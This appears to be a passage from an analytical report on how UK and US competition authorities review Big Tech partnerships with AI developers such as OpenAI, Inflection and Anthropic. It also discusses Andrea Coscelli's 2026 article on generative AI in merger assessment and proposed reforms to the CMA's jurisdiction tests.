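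In the United States, merger law covers purchases of assets as well as shares, and courts have read "assets" broadly. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) gives the example of an exclusive licence to distribute a television series, which counted as an acquisition of assets. An acqui-hire with a technology licence might count too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already looking into Inflection in June 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported in July that the agency was also asking about Amazon's similar deal with the start-up Adept.

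According to *AI Talks* (2025), training slides from the law firm Cooley, the FTC had by May 2025 investigated whether companies were choosing deal structures to avoid the US filing rules. Cooley advised companies planning acqui-hires to consider the European and UK authorities' broader view of jurisdiction. The European Commission has said it will watch for deals that absorb a start-up's key employees and know-how, but jurisdictional thresholds still limit what it can do.

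A pending case may settle how far the Commission can go below those thresholds. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, reports that Nvidia has challenged the Commission's review of its purchase of Run:ai, a small Israeli start-up, and that a ruling is due in December 2026. Nvidia is openly buying the whole of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for $12.93 billion, but the same problem arises because Hugging Face's annual revenue is only $150 million.

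### Are these deals mergers in substance?

Critics of the deals think the companies designed them to escape merger control. *Microsoft’s “partnership” with OpenAI* (2024), by the British campaign group Foxglove, describes that deal as "carefully constructed to avoid looking like a buyout". In ARTICLE 19's *CMA’s invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024), a coalition of civil-society groups calls the Inflection, Mistral and Amazon/Anthropic deals "roll-ups", a term for buying up many smaller companies in one industry. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, calls the Inflection deal a "virtual acquisition".

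The form of the deals fits this suspicion. Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes and no board seat, which helped Google avoid a finding of material influence. But a developer that wants to stay independent would ask for the same terms, so the terms alone don't show who proposed them or why. The East Anglian Daily Times reported that, after the Google decision, a spokesperson for Anthropic described it as an independent company.

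The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, defended Microsoft's deals. Its *Comments to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority* (2023) argued that Microsoft and OpenAI remained distinct enterprises because Microsoft lacked corporate control. This misreads UK law, and Microsoft later accepted that it had material influence over OpenAI. ITIF (2024) made a similar argument about Inflection, and the CMA rejected it. However, the CMA broadly agreed with ITIF that the Inflection deal did not harm competition.

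Defenders of the partnerships have a stronger argument when they say that AI developers need money and computing power. The CMA accepted that partnerships can give developers scarce resources and bring their models to market faster. This is a good reason not to ban partnerships, but it doesn't show whether a particular investor needed an exclusive licence or a say in whom the developer could work with. OpenAI found other investors and suppliers in 2024 and 2025, which suggests that by then it could get much of what it needed without giving one company so much influence.

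The critics' claim that the deals bring rivals under the incumbents' control is too strong for Anthropic, at least on the published evidence. Anthropic took money and computing power from both Amazon and Google, so it could use its relationship with one to bargain with the other. The claim is closer to the truth for OpenAI. Microsoft used its position to try to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims, and may sometimes have succeeded. The claim fits Inflection best, because Microsoft took over the core of its business and left a company that had to start again with new managers.

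Influence can also do harm without amounting to control. Tech Policy Press' *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* counts eight AI deals that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023, nearly all of which fell outside merger law. It attributes this to tests that cover control but not the power that comes from partial stakes and computing contracts. The UK is a partial exception, because its material influence test can cover such deals. But the CMA did not use that test on Microsoft's deal when it had the chance in 2019, and in Amazon's case it never reached the question of material influence.

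In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would hold about 27% of OpenAI's restructured business and give up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. The stake could give Microsoft more influence through votes, but losing the supply right would reduce its control over OpenAI's computing power. Neither change by itself would let Microsoft decide OpenAI's policy.

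Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. If Amazon or Google held voting shares, the CMA's reasoning in the Google case would no longer apply. The CMA could review the change as a new merger if the votes gave either company material influence for the first time. Anthropic's growth since 2024 has probably made the size tests much easier to meet.

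## 2025 and 2026: Coscelli on the growth agenda and on generative AI in merger review

In April 2025 Coscelli was the guest on *The CMA Adopts a Growth Agenda*, an episode of the competition podcast Rethinking Antitrust. The episode was about the Labour government's plan to redirect the CMA towards economic growth. Ministers had removed the agency's chair three months earlier.

Around Christmas 2024 the government wrote to each of the UK's economic regulators to ask for five ideas to promote growth. According to two Glasgow law lecturers, Eben and Reader (2025), in *United Kingdom*, the CMA's reply largely repeated its draft annual plan, and ministers found it "particularly disappointing". A week later they told the chair, Marcus Bokkerink, to step down. His interim replacement was Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's UK business. Weil's *Growth Will Tear Us Apart?* (2025) quotes the Business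 Secretary as saying the government wanted regulators to be "supercharging the economy with pro-business decisions".

In May 2025, three weeks after the podcast, the government issued a strategic steer, a statement of its priorities for the CMA, asking the agency to favour growth and investment wherever it has discretion. The steer isn't binding, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out. It could still affect AI partnerships, because companies seldom notify them as mergers and CMA staff have to choose whether to look into them.

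According to Eben and Reader, Coscelli said on the podcast that senior Conservative ministers told him early in his time as chief executive to be "more interventionist" to help the average consumer. He attributed this to how they had interpreted the Brexit vote. He also recalled complaints from businesses, especially blue-chip investors, who often cited the threat of CMA enforcement as a reason not to invest in the UK, and frequently as the main one. Eben and Reader argue that companies have strong motives to exaggerate such complaints and that the CMA's reputation for overreach is largely undeserved.

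Coscelli thought Labour had generally supported the CMA while in opposition. He doubted that removing a chair who came from business and understood growth was the smartest move "from a PR point of view". However, he saw the choice of a former Amazon executive as a signal to investors.

If his account is right, the CMA's stricter approach to mergers after 2016 was partly what the government at the time had asked for, so the agency's record in those years is a less reliable guide to his own preferences. In the remarks that Eben and Reader report, he neither supports nor opposes a softer merger policy, and he doesn't mention any AI deal. The episode's summary includes the podcast's question about whether the CMA had always supported growth, but not his answer.

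### The 2026 article on generative AI

A year later Coscelli wrote about AI directly in *Generative AI and Competitive Disruption*, with Emily Chissell, Nitika Bagaria and Tega Akati-Udi. The article appeared in the CPI Antitrust Chronicle on 28 April 2026 and on Keystone's website. Keystone advises companies on merger reviews, and some of those companies would benefit if authorities accepted the article's argument.

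Coscelli and colleagues begin with a fall in share prices. Early in 2026 Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model and added marketing, legal and finance features to Claude Cowork, a tool for office work. Between 29 January and 4 February, shares in the London Stock Exchange Group, which sells financial data, fell 12%. Shares in Thomson Reuters, whose products include legal information, fell 20%, and shares in the advertising group Publicis fell about 10%. Investors evidently expected AI tools to take business from such companies. If they were right, an authority that ignores AI when reviewing a merger between two such companies may overestimate the merged company's market power.

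Most of the article's examples are established companies that use AI in their own work. The property website Rightmove has 27 AI projects under way. Novo Nordisk automates documents for drug regulators, DHL predicts parcel volumes, and BMW has an assistant that helps factory workers fix equipment. UBS makes videos in which AI avatars of its analysts read AI-written scripts. These examples show that AI use has spread well beyond technology companies, but not that competition has increased, since an incumbent that cuts its costs may become harder to challenge.

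Coscelli and colleagues recognise this problem, and their framework is mainly about when AI helps challengers and when it helps incumbents. They distinguish three kinds of cost.

Fixed operating costs are overheads such as accounting and administration, which a company has to pay however little it sells. Suppose a new seller of contract-review software has overheads of £2 million a year and earns £500 from each customer after the cost of serving them. It needs 4,000 customers to break even, but only 2,400 if AI tools cut its overheads to £1.2 million. That makes it easier for new sellers to enter the market, so a merger between two existing sellers is less worrying.

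But this depends on who can make the savings. If every company can, they compete on more equal terms, and young companies may even have an advantage because they have no old contracts or equipment to work around. If the savings require something only the leaders have, such as years of proprietary data, AI strengthens the leaders. In that case a merger might help competition by letting two smaller companies combine what they have and catch up.

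Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. If AI lowers it equally for everyone, competition doesn't change, and customers gain if companies pass on the savings. If it falls for only one company, that company may cut its prices to keep others out. According to the article, this strategy requires certain conditions, including substantial market power and a good chance of recovering the losses later.

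The third kind of cost is spending that companies choose to make and can't get back, such as research and development. Coscelli and colleagues draw on the economist John Sutton to explain why cheaper research may hurt newcomers. Where customers care a lot about quality, cheaper research gives every company a reason to do more of it, since the best product wins a larger share of the market. Total spending rises, and a newcomer has to match it. The rise slows only if extra research stops improving the product much, or if customers stop caring about the improvements.

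A merger in such an industry could raise the barriers further, or it could give two smaller companies the scale to keep up with larger competitors. The framework identifies what an authority would need to find out about the industry, but not which outcome is more likely.

### Can an authority verify the disruption?

The obvious objection is that any two merging companies can easily claim AI is about to transform their market, and no one can check the claim until after the merger is complete.

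The article suggests several kinds of evidence, including event studies, which measure how share prices move when a new AI tool comes out. Others are the number of start-ups entering the market, venture capital investment, falling fixed costs, incumbents' heavy spending on AI, and customers' willingness to switch to AI alternatives.

The merging companies can't easily manipulate share prices, but these prices reflect profits expected over decades, whereas merger reviews, as Coscelli and colleagues note, typically look only two or three years ahead. If investors expected constant profits and discounted them at 8% a year, the first three years would make up only about a fifth of a company's value. A 12% fall in its share price could then mean that they expect profits to be unchanged for three years and about 15% lower after that. So the price could fall sharply even with no extra competition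 in the period the authority is examining.

Incumbents' spending on AI is weaker evidence. The article treats it as a sign that they expect competition, but DHL and BMW have good reasons to spend on AI even if no challenger appears. Venture capital shows what investors hope for, and many start-ups fail. Entry by start-ups is more persuasive if they have already won customers from the merging companies. The list leaves out internal documents, which the CMA used heavily in the Amazon and Deliveroo case. If managers were worried about AI before they had a merger to defend, their emails and board papers should show it.

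Coscelli and colleagues expect authorities to examine such claims carefully, and accept that the effects of AI will be hard to foresee during a merger inquiry. They say that companies whose case relies on easier entry must show that the benefits will be market-wide and lasting. Their main response to the uncertainty is that companies need "compelling, detailed, industry-informed evidence". This is sensible advice for a company preparing its case, but it gives officials no rule for deciding when the evidence is good enough.

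The answer depends partly on the legal standard of proof. A 60% chance that AI entrants will arrive in time to prevent harm could be enough to clear a merger at phase 2, but not at phase 1, where timely entry would have to be close to certain.

The article is in some tension with Coscelli's record in office. The CMA's 2021 guidelines grew partly out of doubts about promises of efficiencies and new entrants, and the article asks authorities to take a new version of both promises seriously. The two positions are compatible if authorities demand strong evidence for the new promises, as the article says they probably will. Coscelli argued in 2020 that the legal test still applies under uncertainty, and the same principle applies to companies that rely on an uncertain forecast to get a merger cleared.

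The evidence can also count against a merger. If Thomson Reuters' share price had just fallen 20% because of a start-up's legal AI tool, and Thomson Reuters then wanted to buy the start-up, an authority worried about killer acquisitions could treat the fall as evidence that the start-up was a serious threat.

As of April 2026, authorities had little experience with these arguments. Coscelli and colleagues found only one CMA merger assessment outside the technology sector that mentioned uses of generative AI. That assessment, of the merger between the image libraries Getty Images and Shutterstock, mentioned them briefly.

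### Who controls the AI developers

The article is about how AI should affect the review of mergers, such as one between two banks or two publishers. The AI partnerships raise a different question, which is whether a large technology company controls or influences the developer it has funded. The article's arguments don't settle whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was a merger. Partnerships appear only in a footnote, which excludes them from the article's count of CMA cases.

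In another footnote, which is closer to the subject, Coscelli and colleagues say that companies relying on easier entry must also show that restricted access to the inputs for AI tools will not deter entry. For many start-ups, the most important input will be someone else's model. If a large investor can influence that model's developer and also sells a product that competes with the start-up's, it may want the developer to charge the start-up more or refuse to supply it. Whether AI makes other markets more competitive therefore depends partly on who influences the developers. This is an inference from the footnote that Coscelli and colleagues do not draw themselves.

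Their point about research races could also support the partnerships. Training a leading model is very expensive, so a smaller developer may need a rich investor to stay in the race. That would justify the investment, but not necessarily exclusive rights or a say in the developer's strategy.

### Proposals to narrow the UK tests

UK officials can examine that influence only if a deal passes the jurisdiction tests, which the government proposed in January 2026 to tighten. The law firm Linklaters describes the CMA's merger jurisdiction as one of the broadest in the world. According to Eben and Reader, investors complained during Labour's consultations with business that the CMA interpreted material influence and the share of supply test too broadly.

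The government proposes a closed list of factors for material influence. According to Paul, Weiss, these are shareholdings or voting rights, board representation, vetoes over strategic decisions, rights to confidential strategic information, and commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements. Ministers could change the list if new competition problems arose.

Most of the AI partnerships would probably still be open to merger review. Microsoft's influence over OpenAI came largely from supplying its computing power, which is a commercial arrangement. Amazon's 16% stake in Deliveroo, the main precedent from Coscelli's time, exceeds the 15% shareholding the government has given as an example. Amazon and Google's right to be consulted on Anthropic's significant business decisions is harder to classify. It might count as a right to strategic information, but a company could argue that consultation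 is different.

The plan to limit how the CMA calculates shares of supply might matter more for acqui-hires. In the Inflection case, the CMA counted visits to chatbot websites. Visits might still qualify as a measure of quantity under the plan, but Microsoft would have had one more point to contest.

The law firm Cleary Gottlieb called the changes to the two tests "directionally correct" but said they did not go far enough, because the CMA had sometimes stretched the tests to cover deals with little connection to the UK. The consumer group Which? (2026) thought several of the government's proposals lacked supporting evidence. In *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, the CMA supported "the vast majority" of the proposals.

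Coscelli is not known to have commented on these proposals. His 2026 article mentions the CMA's review of how it assesses merger efficiencies and the European Commission's consultation on its merger guidelines, but not the UK jurisdiction tests.

The Competition Reform Bill announced in May 2026 would clarify the tests, according to Norton Rose Fulbright, but the UK has since changed prime minister. The current tests apply until the bill becomes law. In September the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, called for a new steer saying that bold enforcement is good for growth. The government responded that it still backed the CMA "to use all its tools as robustly as it considers necessary", according to a blog post by a web developer who attended the launch (Lawson, 2026, *CMA*).
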